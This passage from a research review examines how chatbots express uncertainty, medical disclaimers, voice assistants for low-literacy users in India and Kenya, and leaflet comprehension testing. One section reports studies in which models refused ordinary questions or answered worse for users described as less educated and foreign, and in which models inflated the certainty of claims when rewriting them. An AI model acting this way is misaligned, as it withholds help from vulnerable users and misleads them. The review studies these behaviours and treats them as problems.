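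The overall shift towards confidence is small and uncertain. The researchers define the change as the original score minus the translated one, so a positive change should mean a loss of confidence, but they interpret it as a gain. Translating a text into Kannada and back also can't show what a Kannada reader would see, because the mistake could have happened on the way back. More usefully, changes in confidence were unrelated to an automatic score for translation quality, at least in the six languages checked, so a translation can score well and still have the wrong hedge.

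In *Evaluating the translation of deontic and epistemic modal expressions in legal texts*, Su, Kwok and Liu (2026) found that GPT-4 altered expressions of possibility and obligation in 50 Hong Kong court judgments more often than human translators did, and used a narrower range of them.

Models can change the strength of a claim even without translating it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that when rewriting English text, most of the five models they tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase its certainty as to reduce it. When the models simplified sentences from X-ray reports for patients, they changed the certainty in 13% to 27% of cases. This is worrying because people with limited literacy are the most likely to need the simplified version and the least able to compare it with the original.

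A hedge can also keep its meaning in translation and still sound wrong. In a small pilot for their study, Datta and Baitalik found that the model used as a judge accepted 95% of correct answers without a hedge but only 60% of those with one, partly because some of the Hindi hedges were unnatural or ambiguous. After the researchers rewrote the hedges more simply and naturally and built a much larger test, the judge accepted over 99% of both. A person who reads Hindi slowly could struggle with the same awkward sentences, and a smooth translation back into English wouldn't reveal the problem.

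## Medical disclaimers in chatbot answers

A disclaimer limits what a text should be used for, as in "this is not medical advice". It covers the whole answer, whereas a hedge marks one claim as doubtful. Someone who asks a chatbot about heartburn from ibuprofen might read "I'm an AI, not a doctor", which is a disclaimer, or "consult a doctor if you're worried", which is general advice. Unlike either of these, a warning gives a specific sign to look for and what to do about it, as in "If your stools turn black, stop the tablets and get medical help straight away."

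In a March 2026 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, 32% of adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year (cited in Tanatarova, 2026, *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*). In another KFF poll, 29% said they used chatbots for this at least monthly. Lower-income adults were more likely to give cost and access to care as reasons for turning to AI or social media, so some of them may be unable to follow the advice to "consult a doctor". The polls don't show how many of these people have limited literacy.

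### The fall from 26% to 1%

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted disclaimers in answers to 500 common medical questions, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicine safety, mental health and test results. Each model answered every question three times.

| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
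|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The years are when the models were released. The researchers collected all the answers between February and April 2025, so the table compares older and newer models rather than what users saw in each year.

The researchers used software to search for disclaimers such as "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and also reviewed answers by hand. They deliberately didn't count advice to see a doctor. Under this rule, "I am an AI" could count as a disclaimer even when dangerous advice follows it, even though the warning about black stools doesn't count. The rule makes sense for counting disclaimers, but the study therefore can't show whether chatbots stopped sending people to doctors.

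The study also missed the notices that companies display outside the answer, such as the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of products like ChatGPT, because it accessed the models through developer APIs, which don't show them.

The trend depends on very few models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, the oldest model, which included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicine safety. Without the mental-health questions, its average would be about 13%. Much of the 2024 figure comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. If the yearly figure is a simple average of the nine models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for about 85% of it.

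Sharma and colleagues also gave models 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin, with questions like "What does my mammogram mean?" They report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers in 26.9% of its answers about mammograms, 68.8% for X-rays and 26.0% for skin. The other three 2025 models included almost none, so the average for all four is about 10%. Disclaimers on image answers therefore became rarer, but probably by much less than reported.

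### Newer models

A larger count from November 2026 separates disclaimers from advice to see a professional. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 old and new models. They wrote each of 19 cases in three ways, as a clinician, a relative or the patient might describe it. Another model then checked the answers. Overall, 11% had a disclaimer and 85% advised seeing a professional. These are some of the results for questions written as a patient might ask them:

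| Model | Disclaimer | Advice to see a professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1% | 93% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 91% | 99% |

Under Sharma and colleagues' rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would score zero, although it told all of these imaginary patients to see a professional. Grok 3 included no disclaimers in the earlier study, but Grok 4.6 included them in 40% of these answers. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across model families or generations.

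The two studies' percentages don't form a single trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo had disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental-health answers in one study and 12% in the other, so the choice of questions and the counting method matter a great deal. The figure for advice to see a professional may also be too high. In a sample checked by both people and the model, people found such advice in 74% of answers and the model flagged it in 85%. "Talk to a professional" can also be as vague as a disclaimer if the answer doesn't say how soon, or which symptoms make it urgent.

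### Remembering a notice and acting on it

People can remember a label without learning much from it. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them about a policy. Of those who saw a label beforehand saying that it was AI, 97.8% remembered the label afterwards. Of those who saw no label, 98% still knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label. Simply asking people whether they saw a notice therefore exaggerates how many noticed it.

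This may be why such labels do so little. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat identifying the chatbot as AI. That banner made no detectable difference to their trust or to anything else the researchers measured. Other banners added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one of these also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

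The longer banners reduced trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the type of trust. But people who saw them were still about as sure that they had been right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. A small effect is still possible, because the confidence intervals include a fall of up to 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt. The banners also warned of a danger without suggesting what to do about it, such as asking the chatbot for the other person's side.

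A warning can work when it tells people something they didn't know. A third group in the policy experiment learned beforehand that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and 79.1% remembered this. The disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. Similarly, in an experiment with AI-written articles (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*), a bare disclaimer about mistakes didn't significantly reduce trust in AI-generated information, but explaining why such content can mislead people did.

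*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) showed 500 American adults five sample health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the usual notice, "AI can make mistakes", below the conversations. The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual notice and 2.73 with the cards. Trust fell further when the cards described risks specific to health.

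The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the usual notice). The researchers didn't check whether those decisions improved, so people may also have trusted good answers less. Participants had to stay on each card for at least five seconds and rate its importance, which few would do at home. Everyone saw the usual notice, so the experiment can't show whether that notice has any effect.

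People who knew more about AI, as measured by two quiz questions, felt more confident about when to rely on it after reading the cards. Those who knew less lost more trust but gained no confidence. People who don't enjoy effortful thinking ended up less confident than similar people who saw only the usual notice. None of this measures reading ability, and at most eight of the 500 participants had not finished high school. Still, people who find reading tiring could easily also end up more worried about chatbots without getting better at using them.

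### Keep the disclaimer or replace it

Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to be compulsory in every medical answer. They argue that chatbots sound authoritative even when they are wrong, and that users may mistake a fluent answer for one that a doctor has approved. In their view, even a highly accurate model needs disclaimers because it is no substitute for professional medical advice. They think it may be a safety problem that the more accurate image models had fewer disclaimers. A disclaimer is also easy to add, and it could help the occasional user who thinks a doctor is answering.

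Opponents of general notices say that most people already know what the notices tell them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and 70% said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Participants also marked phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. "AI can make mistakes" received 1.5 favourable marks for every unfavourable one, compared with 4.0 for "Verify the results." The researchers, from Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public-information campaigns, advise companies to tell people how to check AI output instead of repeating vague warnings.

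The survey shows what people like, which is a poor guide to what helps them. Women in Vahabi's study of breast-screening brochures mostly preferred numbers but understood words better. Some survey participants also asked how they were supposed to "verify the results", and people who struggle with medical web pages may be unable to do so.

The wording of a typical disclaimer is a problem for weak readers. "This advice is not a substitute for professional medical opinion" scores at about grade 12 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula. The formula exaggerates the difficulty of single sentences, but this one does use hard words, and it doesn't tell readers what to do. The medicine sticker "For external use only" doesn't tell them either, and few of the weakest readers understood it.

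That disclaimer comes from *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a survey in which 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, judged 15 chatbot answers about problems such as heartburn and chest pain. Depending on the answer, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, and between 41% and just under 90% when there wasn't. The highest figure with a disclaimer was for an answer that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous. Since 76.5% of participants disagreed that this advice was accurate, they may have wanted a second opinion because of the advice rather than the disclaimer.

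The survey can't separate the two explanations because the researchers didn't vary the disclaimer while keeping the rest of the answer the same. Only six participants said they weren't confident about understanding health information, and nobody took a reading test. Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings tied to the symptom, such as telling someone with chest pain to call emergency services immediately. Such warnings are sensible and resemble the plain instructions that worked on medicine stickers, but Denecke and Gabarron didn't test them against a general disclaimer.

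A specific warning also has to be right, because a clear instruction to wait at home would be worse than a vague disclaimer for a reader who needs an ambulance. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested one model on symptoms described in Japanese and argued that safety depends on the action the model recommends, not on general language about urgency. The model had to choose one of ten actions, from waiting to calling an ambulance, and it persistently chose actions that weren't urgent enough for some dangerous symptoms.

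### Advice lost between chatbot and user

Chatbot users often miss even good advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot based on a 2024 model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

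When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, compared with only 66% to 73% in conversations with participants. These participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The group without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The models alone identified the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the group without an assigned chatbot.

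Part of the loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read in detail, the first message left out important information. The rest came from what people did with the answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

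A disclaimer wouldn't solve either problem. It doesn't help people work out which symptoms to mention, and if it lowers their trust in everything, they may discard correct suggestions along with wrong ones. For example, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to a chatbot in very similar words. It told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The warning "AI can make mistakes" would have been true in both cases, but it wouldn't have shown the second person that they needed to call an ambulance.

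Bean and colleagues asked participants about their education and English fluency but didn't break down their main results by either. Weak readers would probably have more trouble both writing a full description and finding the important sentence in a long reply. Newer models may produce better questions. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) also raises the possibility that Britain's National Health Service could teach patients to use chatbots safely.

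### Lawsuits and legal duties

Tanatarova describes two lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT's health advice. In one, a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. In the other, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after reducing her medication, alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous and inaccurate advice. A general disclaimer wouldn't have told either patient which part of the advice to distrust.

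Lawmakers have so far focused more on whether people get a notice than on whether they understand it. Ibrahim and colleagues found no detectable effect from a plain AI label in their experiment, yet they describe such labels as the focus of recent proposals on social uses of AI. They cite California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, and a New York bill on AI companions for minors. In medicine, a draft Utah bill from November 2026 would require that patients be told when certain AI systems are used. It would also define the legal responsibility of parties including developers, doctors and healthcare organisations when AI errors harm patients.

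Zhou, Tu and colleagues report that most of the companies' own notices are short ones like "AI can make mistakes". An inspector could confirm from a screenshot that such a notice appears, but would need to question users to find out whether they understood it. Drug companies in Europe already have to test medicine leaflets with users in this way. Neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor Tanatarova mentions a similar requirement for chatbots.

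## Spoken and local-language assistants for people who read little

A spoken assistant spares people who read little from having to read a screen. *FormBharo* (2026) describes a phone agent that fills in forms for people in rural India. It cites a 2009 study in which callers finished more tasks with a well-designed speech system than with a touch-tone one, whether or not they read well. But judging how far to trust an answer is harder than finishing a call. Some of these assistants talk to the public, while others mainly serve the health workers and farm advisers who pass the advice on.

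### ASHABot, a health assistant in Hindi

India has nearly a million ASHAs, volunteer health workers who get three or four weeks of initial training and mostly look after mothers and children. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024) describe a WhatsApp chatbot they built to answer ASHAs' questions in Hindi, by text or voice. It uses GPT-4 to write answers from handbooks and government guidelines. If the answer isn't in these documents, the chatbot replies "I don't know" and sends the question to several of the nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs. At least three have to agree before it passes on their answer.

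In 2024, 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in Rajasthan used the chatbot for 107 days. The ASHAs sent 1,612 medical questions, and the chatbot replied "I don't know" to 264 of them. The nurse-midwives agreed on answers to only 19 of those, and their answers took 59 hours on average to arrive. By then, the ASHA had usually found out some other way.

The ASHAs seem to have understood the chatbot's "I don't know" well enough. If the question was urgent, they asked a doctor or a nurse-midwife, or looked in a handbook. If they already knew part of the answer, they used that and often tried the chatbot again later. If they were only curious, they dropped the question. Some trusted the chatbot more because it sometimes answered "I don't know".

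Voice also raised doubts about whether the chatbot had understood the question. It once turned a question about a baby's slow breathing into one about a "slow mother-in-law", because the Hindi words *saans* and *saas* sound alike. The reply said there might be a translation error and answered a best guess at what the ASHA had meant. This hedge is useful because it shows the user exactly what to check. When the chatbot couldn't answer a spoken question, it also displayed a transcript of the question. The transcript helps only people who can read it, and it made some ASHAs nervous about using voice. One of them preferred to ask her nurse-midwife which vaccine to give.

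Two doctors gave samples of the chatbot's answers average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%, and the ASHAs rated 96% of the answers they were polled on as helpful. Ramjee and colleagues didn't test whether the ASHAs understood the answers. They describe ASHAs as "low-literate", but 15 of the 18 they interviewed had at least a 12th-grade education, and nobody took a reading test.

A field worker had also given the ASHAs a spoken warning during a 15-minute training session, telling them that the chatbot could be wrong and that they should ask their nurse-midwife if unsure. They checked its answers at first, but checked less as the answers kept turning out right. Checking less was reasonable up to a point, but Ramjee and colleagues concluded that some ASHAs relied on the chatbot too much even after the training.

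### Farmer.Chat, and farming advice by phone

Farmer.Chat gives farming advice in Kenya, India, Ethiopia and Nigeria, in languages including Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Hindi and Telugu. Users can type or speak, and the answers include voice notes for people who can't read (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, *Farmer.Chat*, 2024). In Kenya, many users are government advisers or "lead farmers", who each support 15 to 30 others. A farmer who reads poorly may therefore hear the advice from a neighbour, who can explain it but may leave out any uncertainty in the original answer.

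The system answered about 75% of questions. Two-thirds of those it didn't answer concerned farming topics that its documents didn't cover well enough, and the rest were about unsupported crops or weren't about farming. Singh and colleagues don't describe any hedge for weak answers or any way to pass a question to an expert.

A hedge would often have been justified, since another model compared the answers with their source documents and gave about 10% a low score for accuracy. In one case the system confused bacterial blight with late blight in coffee, so a farmer could have received a fluent voice note about the wrong disease. Yet one lead farmer told the researchers that the answers were "100% correct."

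Singh and colleagues measured clarity with a readability formula, and most answers scored between 60 and 80 out of 100, where higher means easier. The formula was designed for written English, so the score doesn't show how well a farmer understands a Swahili voice note. Despite these scores, some users found the measurements too complicated, and a 55-year-old lead farmer asked for less mathematics because some farmers "didn't go to school". Printing a number beside a probability phrase helps many readers, but reading out "very unlikely, 5 to 20 per cent" might confuse these listeners.

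A survey of over 800 users of Farmer.Chat and similar assistants in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar provides slightly better evidence. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33% said the information was not easy to understand, and that farmers with less education were more likely to say so. The figure for typical farmers is probably higher, because 30% of those surveyed had a degree or other higher qualification. The survey also relied on people's own opinions, so a farmer who took "this may kill the pest" as a promise could sincerely report that the answer was easy to understand.

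### Hedge, decline or ask a person

Suppose a farmer asks how much pesticide to use, and the assistant finds a dose that may not apply to the farmer's crop. It could give the dose with a hedge, answer "I don't know", or send the question to an expert.

| Response | What the farmer has to do | What staff have to do |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but I think it's 20 ml" | notice the doubt, remember it and decide whether to check | nothing, unless the farmer asks them |
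| "I don't know" | find the answer elsewhere or go without | answer farmers who come to them |
| "I'll ask an expert" | wait, and notice the reply when it comes | read or listen to the question, answer it and take responsibility |

A hedge is the cheapest option for the organisation, but it leaves the hardest decision to the farmer. It also depends on the assistant detecting its own errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which perfectly placed hedges cut people's acceptance of an AI system's wrong answers from 59% to 34%. When the system placed hedges based on its own uncertainty, it hedged 29 wrong answers and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong answers fell from 57% to 41%, which wasn't statistically significant, while acceptance of the hedged right answers fell from 87% to 49%. By a rough calculation, the hedges led people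 to reject about five more wrong answers and about five more right ones. People also accepted slightly more of the errors the system hadn't hedged.

"I don't know" is much easier to understand than a hedged answer, and it doesn't give the farmer a dose that may be wrong. Declining to answer does more harm when the user has no one else to ask. An ASHA, a community health worker in India, has a supervisor, but Collis and colleagues report that Kenya has fewer than one farm adviser for every 1,000 farmers. An assistant that declines too often could leave people guessing.

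Passing questions to experts creates a lot of work for them, as ASHABot shows. The chatbot sent nurse-midwives 6,915 requests, about 26 for every question it couldn't answer, and they agreed to only 22%. They weren't paid for the extra work, and some feared that their answers would be held against them. Most ignored the questions they couldn't answer, and one said that people would judge her if she admitted to not knowing something simple. If all of India's ASHAs used the chatbot at the same rate, it would pass on roughly 120,000 questions a day. Better documents would reduce that number. Requiring fewer than three matching replies would also reduce it, but would let more mistakes through.

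The expert can be wrong too. ASHABot correctly told one ASHA that iron tablets should be taken in the morning on an empty stomach. She had always believed they should be taken at night after food, and her nurse-midwife agreed, so she stuck to the wrong advice.

An assistant can remove some doubt by asking a question first. Farm Vaidya, an Indian company, has a voice assistant for Telugu-speaking farmers that initially gave some wrong doses and skipped important questions. Babu and Ramadugo explain in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* that the developers changed its instructions so that it asks for missing details before answering. Ramadugo runs the company, and the article doesn't report whether farmers understood the advice any better. Still, "Which crop is it for?" is easier to deal with than "it may depend on the crop". ASHABot's nurse-midwives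 had no way to ask follow-up questions, and one didn't answer a question about how long a pregnant woman can safely walk because the answer depended on the pregnancy.

### What changes when the answer is spoken

A reader who misses a hedge such as "I think" can go back to it, but a caller can't. ASHAs valued being able to reread old WhatsApp messages, although many had to delete them because their phones were full. People can replay a voice note but can't easily jump to the sentence they need.

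This makes the end of an answer a bad place for a caveat. The listener may hang up after hearing the dose, or forget the caveat while trying to remember the number. Collis and colleagues note that phone answers have to be short, so a developer may also be tempted to cut the last sentence. Putting the caveat first seems safer, as in "I'm not sure about this, so check with the shop before you spray." Both positions are worth testing, because a listener might also forget an opening caveat by the time they hear the dose.

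A hedge can also be lost when an assistant translates its answer and reads it aloud. In the systems that Collis and colleagues describe, one program turns the farmer's speech into text, another translates it into English, a language model answers, and two more programs translate the answer and read it out. One system misrecognized the Hindi word for "mushroom" as "mosquitoes" and searched for the wrong thing. Nobody has reported how often such systems drop words like "maybe", but translation programs sometimes change the strength of hedges in written text.

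The voice itself also signals confidence. In *Raising Eyebrows and Raising Pitch* (2025), Spapens, Vromans and colleagues showed 100 people videos of a Dutch speaker saying that a plan would succeed, using 28 phrases such as "probably" and "almost never". The speaker's pitch either fell at the end or rose as if asking a question, and his face was either neutral or had a furrowed "thinking" look. Participants rated how certain he seemed, from 1 to 7. The published effects imply roughly these averages:

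| | Falling pitch | Rising pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral face | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Thinking face | 3.7 | 2.2 |

Participants also estimated the chance that the plan would succeed. Rising pitch and the thinking face each pulled their estimates away from the extremes and made them vary more. A doubtful voice can therefore change how likely listeners think a risk is, as well as how confident they think the speaker is. If a voice assistant says that a side effect "almost never" happens and its pitch rises at the end, listeners may think the side effect is more common than the words suggest.

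Developers could match the assistant's tone of voice to its words. *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults* describes a pilot study in which 28 German students rated artificial speech. Rising or falling pitch and hesitations affected how uncertain an answer sounded more than pauses did, and combining cues had a stronger effect. A hesitant voice might therefore help someone who misses the word "possibly" to notice the uncertainty. But it might also make the assistant seem dishonest. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) found in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* that people judge certainty and honesty from much the same features of the voice.

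No published trial seems to have tested whether people with limited literacy understand a spoken hedge from an AI assistant. The participants in Spapens and colleagues' experiment were 22 years old on average and received course credits for taking part. The ASHAs who reacted to "I don't know" are closer to people with limited literacy, but that reply expresses only one degree of uncertainty, so their reactions don't show whether they would distinguish "probably" from "possibly". A trial wouldn't need to involve reading, since people could count out beans to show how likely they think something is.

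### Answers to users described as less educated

An assistant that expresses doubt perfectly could still serve weak readers badly if it gave them worse answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested for this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* by putting a short description of an invented person before each multiple-choice question. One was Alexei, from a small Russian village, who had little schooling and spoke English "but not fancy".

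In one test, the researchers used pairs of descriptions that differed only in education. These are the shares of 1,000 school science questions that each model answered correctly:

| Described user | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 96% | 96% | 89% |
| American, highly educated | 95% | 94% | 67% |
| American, less educated | 96% | 92% | 74% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96% | 95% | 77% |
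| Iranian, less educated | 95% | 69% | 66% |

Claude's result is the most worrying because it answered 26 percentage points fewer of the same questions correctly for an Iranian user when the description mentioned little education. Llama did worse with every description, including the highly educated American's, so its problem may have been the extra text rather than the user's schooling. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed with these descriptions, but it fell two or three points for less educated users with another set.

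Claude lost some points by refusing to answer, since refusals didn't count as correct. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions when the user was described as less educated and foreign, compared with 3.6% when the user wasn't described. The rate was about 3% for less educated Americans and 4% for highly educated foreigners, so the increase came from the combination of low education and foreign origin. GPT-4 almost never refused.

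Some of these refusals sounded like honest doubt. Claude told one user that the question seemed outside their experience and that it didn't want to mislead them, although it answered the same question correctly for others. It also declined to tell a user with Alexei's background when ovulation usually occurs. A user can't tell these refusals, which depended on who seemed to be asking, from ASHABot's "I don't know", which meant that the documents had no answer.

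Real people rarely introduce themselves like Alexei, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions were caricatures that may have exaggerated the effect. They also tested only English. But if a chatbot stores earlier conversations, those could contain the same clues about a user's education.

The models are now old, and no one seems to have directly replicated the study on newer ones. Refusals may now be less of a problem. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% of open-ended medical questions across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. But it varied the language rather than the user's education, and a model can still give some people worse answers even if it never refuses.

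The closest newer test suggests that this still happens. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, rewrote real requests for help with writing into about 191,000 versions at different levels of English fluency and gave them to 34 open models. The models imitated weak vocabulary and organisation, though not spelling mistakes, and gave noticeably worse answers to the least fluent requests than to the most fluent ones. The test didn't cover medical or farming advice. If the pattern holds there, speaking one's own language could help, but only if the assistant translates it into fluent English and keeps the meaning.

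## How to measure whether users understood

For decades, drug regulators and standards bodies have tested whether people understand leaflets, labels and symbols. Their procedures are a good starting point for testing chatbots, although none covers all five steps from noticing a message to acting on it.

### The European leaflet test

European law requires drug companies to consult patients about a leaflet but leaves the method open. The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one method in detail. An interviewer gives one person at a time the leaflet as it will appear in the box and asks 12 to 15 questions aloud. The questions differ from the leaflet in wording and order, so that people can't just match phrases. Participants have to find the right passage, explain it in their own words and say what they would do.

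Passing requires 90% of participants to find the information and 90% of those to understand it, which is 81% overall, or 16 people out of 20. At least 16 people must find and understand the answer to each question, so a perfect result on storage can't make up for a bad one on overdoses.

Tests can usefully measure both whether people find the information and whether they understand it. Yang and colleagues describe a study of three leaflets that followed the EU rules, in which readers located only 75% of topics but understood about 90% of what they found, so they got about 68% of the information overall. Most of the loss came from topics that readers didn't find, which an interviewer would have missed by pointing them to the right sentence.

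The main weakness is that the test uses so few people. When 16 out of 20 understand a message, the true share among all patients could be from 56% to 94% (95% confidence interval). If only 70% of patients would understand it, a group of 20 would still pass about 24% of the time. The company can also revise the leaflet until a round of ten people goes well, and then count that round towards the 20. If the revisions made no difference, that round may have gone well by chance.

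The European Commission encourages companies to include people who find written information difficult in leaflet tests, but doesn't ask them to measure anyone's reading. About a quarter of adults in the OECD survey scored at or below Level 1 in literacy, so a typical group of 20 would contain about five. Four of those five could fail the same question and the leaflet would still pass. Companies also normally need to test the leaflet in only one language, and they then review the translations without testing them on patients.

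### The American label study

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a larger study for some medicines sold without a prescription, and describes it in *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010). The drug company lists the most important messages and sets a target for each in advance, based on how much harm a mistake could do. Participants then apply the label to invented people, for example by deciding whether John, who has diabetes, can take the medicine. They might also have to explain their answer, because half of those who guessed would be right.

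Participants also take a reading test such as REALM or TOFHLA, because the FDA doesn't accept schooling as a substitute. A label passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who understand the message is above the target. If the target is 80% and 85 out of 100 people understand, the interval starts at about 77% and the label fails. If 340 out of 400 understand, the share is the same, but the interval starts at about 81% and the label passes. By this rule, the European result of 16 out of 20 would fail any target above 56%.

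The FDA also warns companies not to offer "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people choose it when they don't know the answer. Many chatbot warnings end with that advice, so a multiple-choice test could make almost any of them look successful. Asking questions aloud may also help, because a weak reader can understand the label and still misread a written question about it.

The study leaves out some of the people most at risk. Its low-literacy group consists of people who read at a fourth- to eighth-grade level or have marginal health literacy, so it can miss people who read at a third-grade level or below, who had the most trouble with medicine stickers. Companies may also exclude people who can't read English.

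The FDA wants separate results for weak readers but doesn't say that this group has to reach the target. If weak readers make up 20% of the sample and 60% of them understand a message, compared with 95% of the others, the overall result is still 88%.

Testing each message separately can also miss a failure to put them together. Yang and colleagues describe a 710-person test of a label for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. In that test, 98.2% understood that they should give the first dose and 90.3% that they should call emergency services immediately, but only 81.1% understood the whole sequence of checking the person, giving the drug and calling for help.

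The FDA acknowledges that none of this shows what people would do at home, and it recommends a separate study of how they use the product.

### Symbols and teach-back

The standard test for symbols is simpler. Under the International Organization for Standardization's *Graphical symbols* (2014), a tester shows people one symbol at a time, with a photograph or a few words about where they would see it. The tester asks "What do you think this symbol means?" and sometimes what they should do when they see it. If someone has trouble reading, the tester can read the instructions aloud and write down the answers. Participants report their level of education, but the tester doesn't measure how well they read.

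ISO lets the organisation that adopts a symbol set the pass mark. Many researchers use 67%, which they attribute to ISO standards, while the American National Standards Institute requires 85% in *Criteria for Safety Symbols* (2011). In *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees*, 13 of 22 workplace signs reached 67%, but only five reached 85%. Eight of the ten medicine pictures that Dowse and colleagues tested in South Africa reached 67%, and five would have reached 85%.

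An average isn't enough, because it can hide poor understanding among people with limited literacy. One of those pictures, for heartburn, passed the 67% threshold because 71% of participants understood it. But only 15 of the 28 participants with inadequate health literacy understood it, compared with 13 of the 14 with adequate health literacy. Inadequate meant a score of 10 or less out of 24 on a South African test for people with limited literacy.

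A draft of the American standard contained another useful rule, which the *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991) repeats. At most 5% of answers could be "critical confusions", or dangerous misreadings. It is worse for 10% of people to take a warning to mean the opposite than for 10% not to understand it. Some patients who read "Do not chew or crush" on a medicine sticker thought they should chew the tablet, and a simple percentage of correct answers would count them the same as people who said "I don't know".

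Symbol tests don't show whether people obey a warning either. ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2001), an earlier edition, notes that obeying a warning also takes the right attitudes and motivation.

Teach-back means asking people to say in their own words what a message means and what they would do. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) recommends it as an everyday check on how well a clinician explained something, so it has no pass mark. Asking "Do you understand?" is not a substitute, because patients tend to say yes either way. If a patient gets something wrong, the clinician explains it differently and asks again until the answer is right.

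This is good for patients, but only their first answer is evidence about the original message, because later answers come after extra help. Describing an instruction can also be easier than following it. According to AHRQ, many patients can correctly say how much medicine they will take and when, but make mistakes when asked to show it, so clinicians should sometimes ask for a demonstration with real tablets.

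Probability phrases are particularly hard to check by asking patients to restate them. A patient who says "bleeding is rare" may only be repeating the word. One who says "it doesn't happen often" has put it in their own words, but could be thinking of one patient in ten or one in 10,000. To find out how likely people think the event is, a tester needs to ask for some kind of quantity, preferably one that doesn't require percentages.

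### Beans and sliders

Economists who study poor rural areas have worked for years on measuring how likely people think a drought or an illness is. In Malawi, people put up to ten beans on a plate, with none for something impossible and ten for something certain. Researchers in India have used 20 beans, so each stands for five percentage points.

*Probabilistic Expectations in Developing Countries* (Delavande, 2014) reviewed such surveys and found that people in places with low literacy can express probabilities. The exact procedure doesn't seem to matter much. *Eliciting probabilistic expectations with visual aids in developing countries* (Delavande, Giné and McKenzie, 2011) reports an experiment in India that varied the number of beans and the order of the questions. The answers were similar, though somewhat more accurate with more beans.

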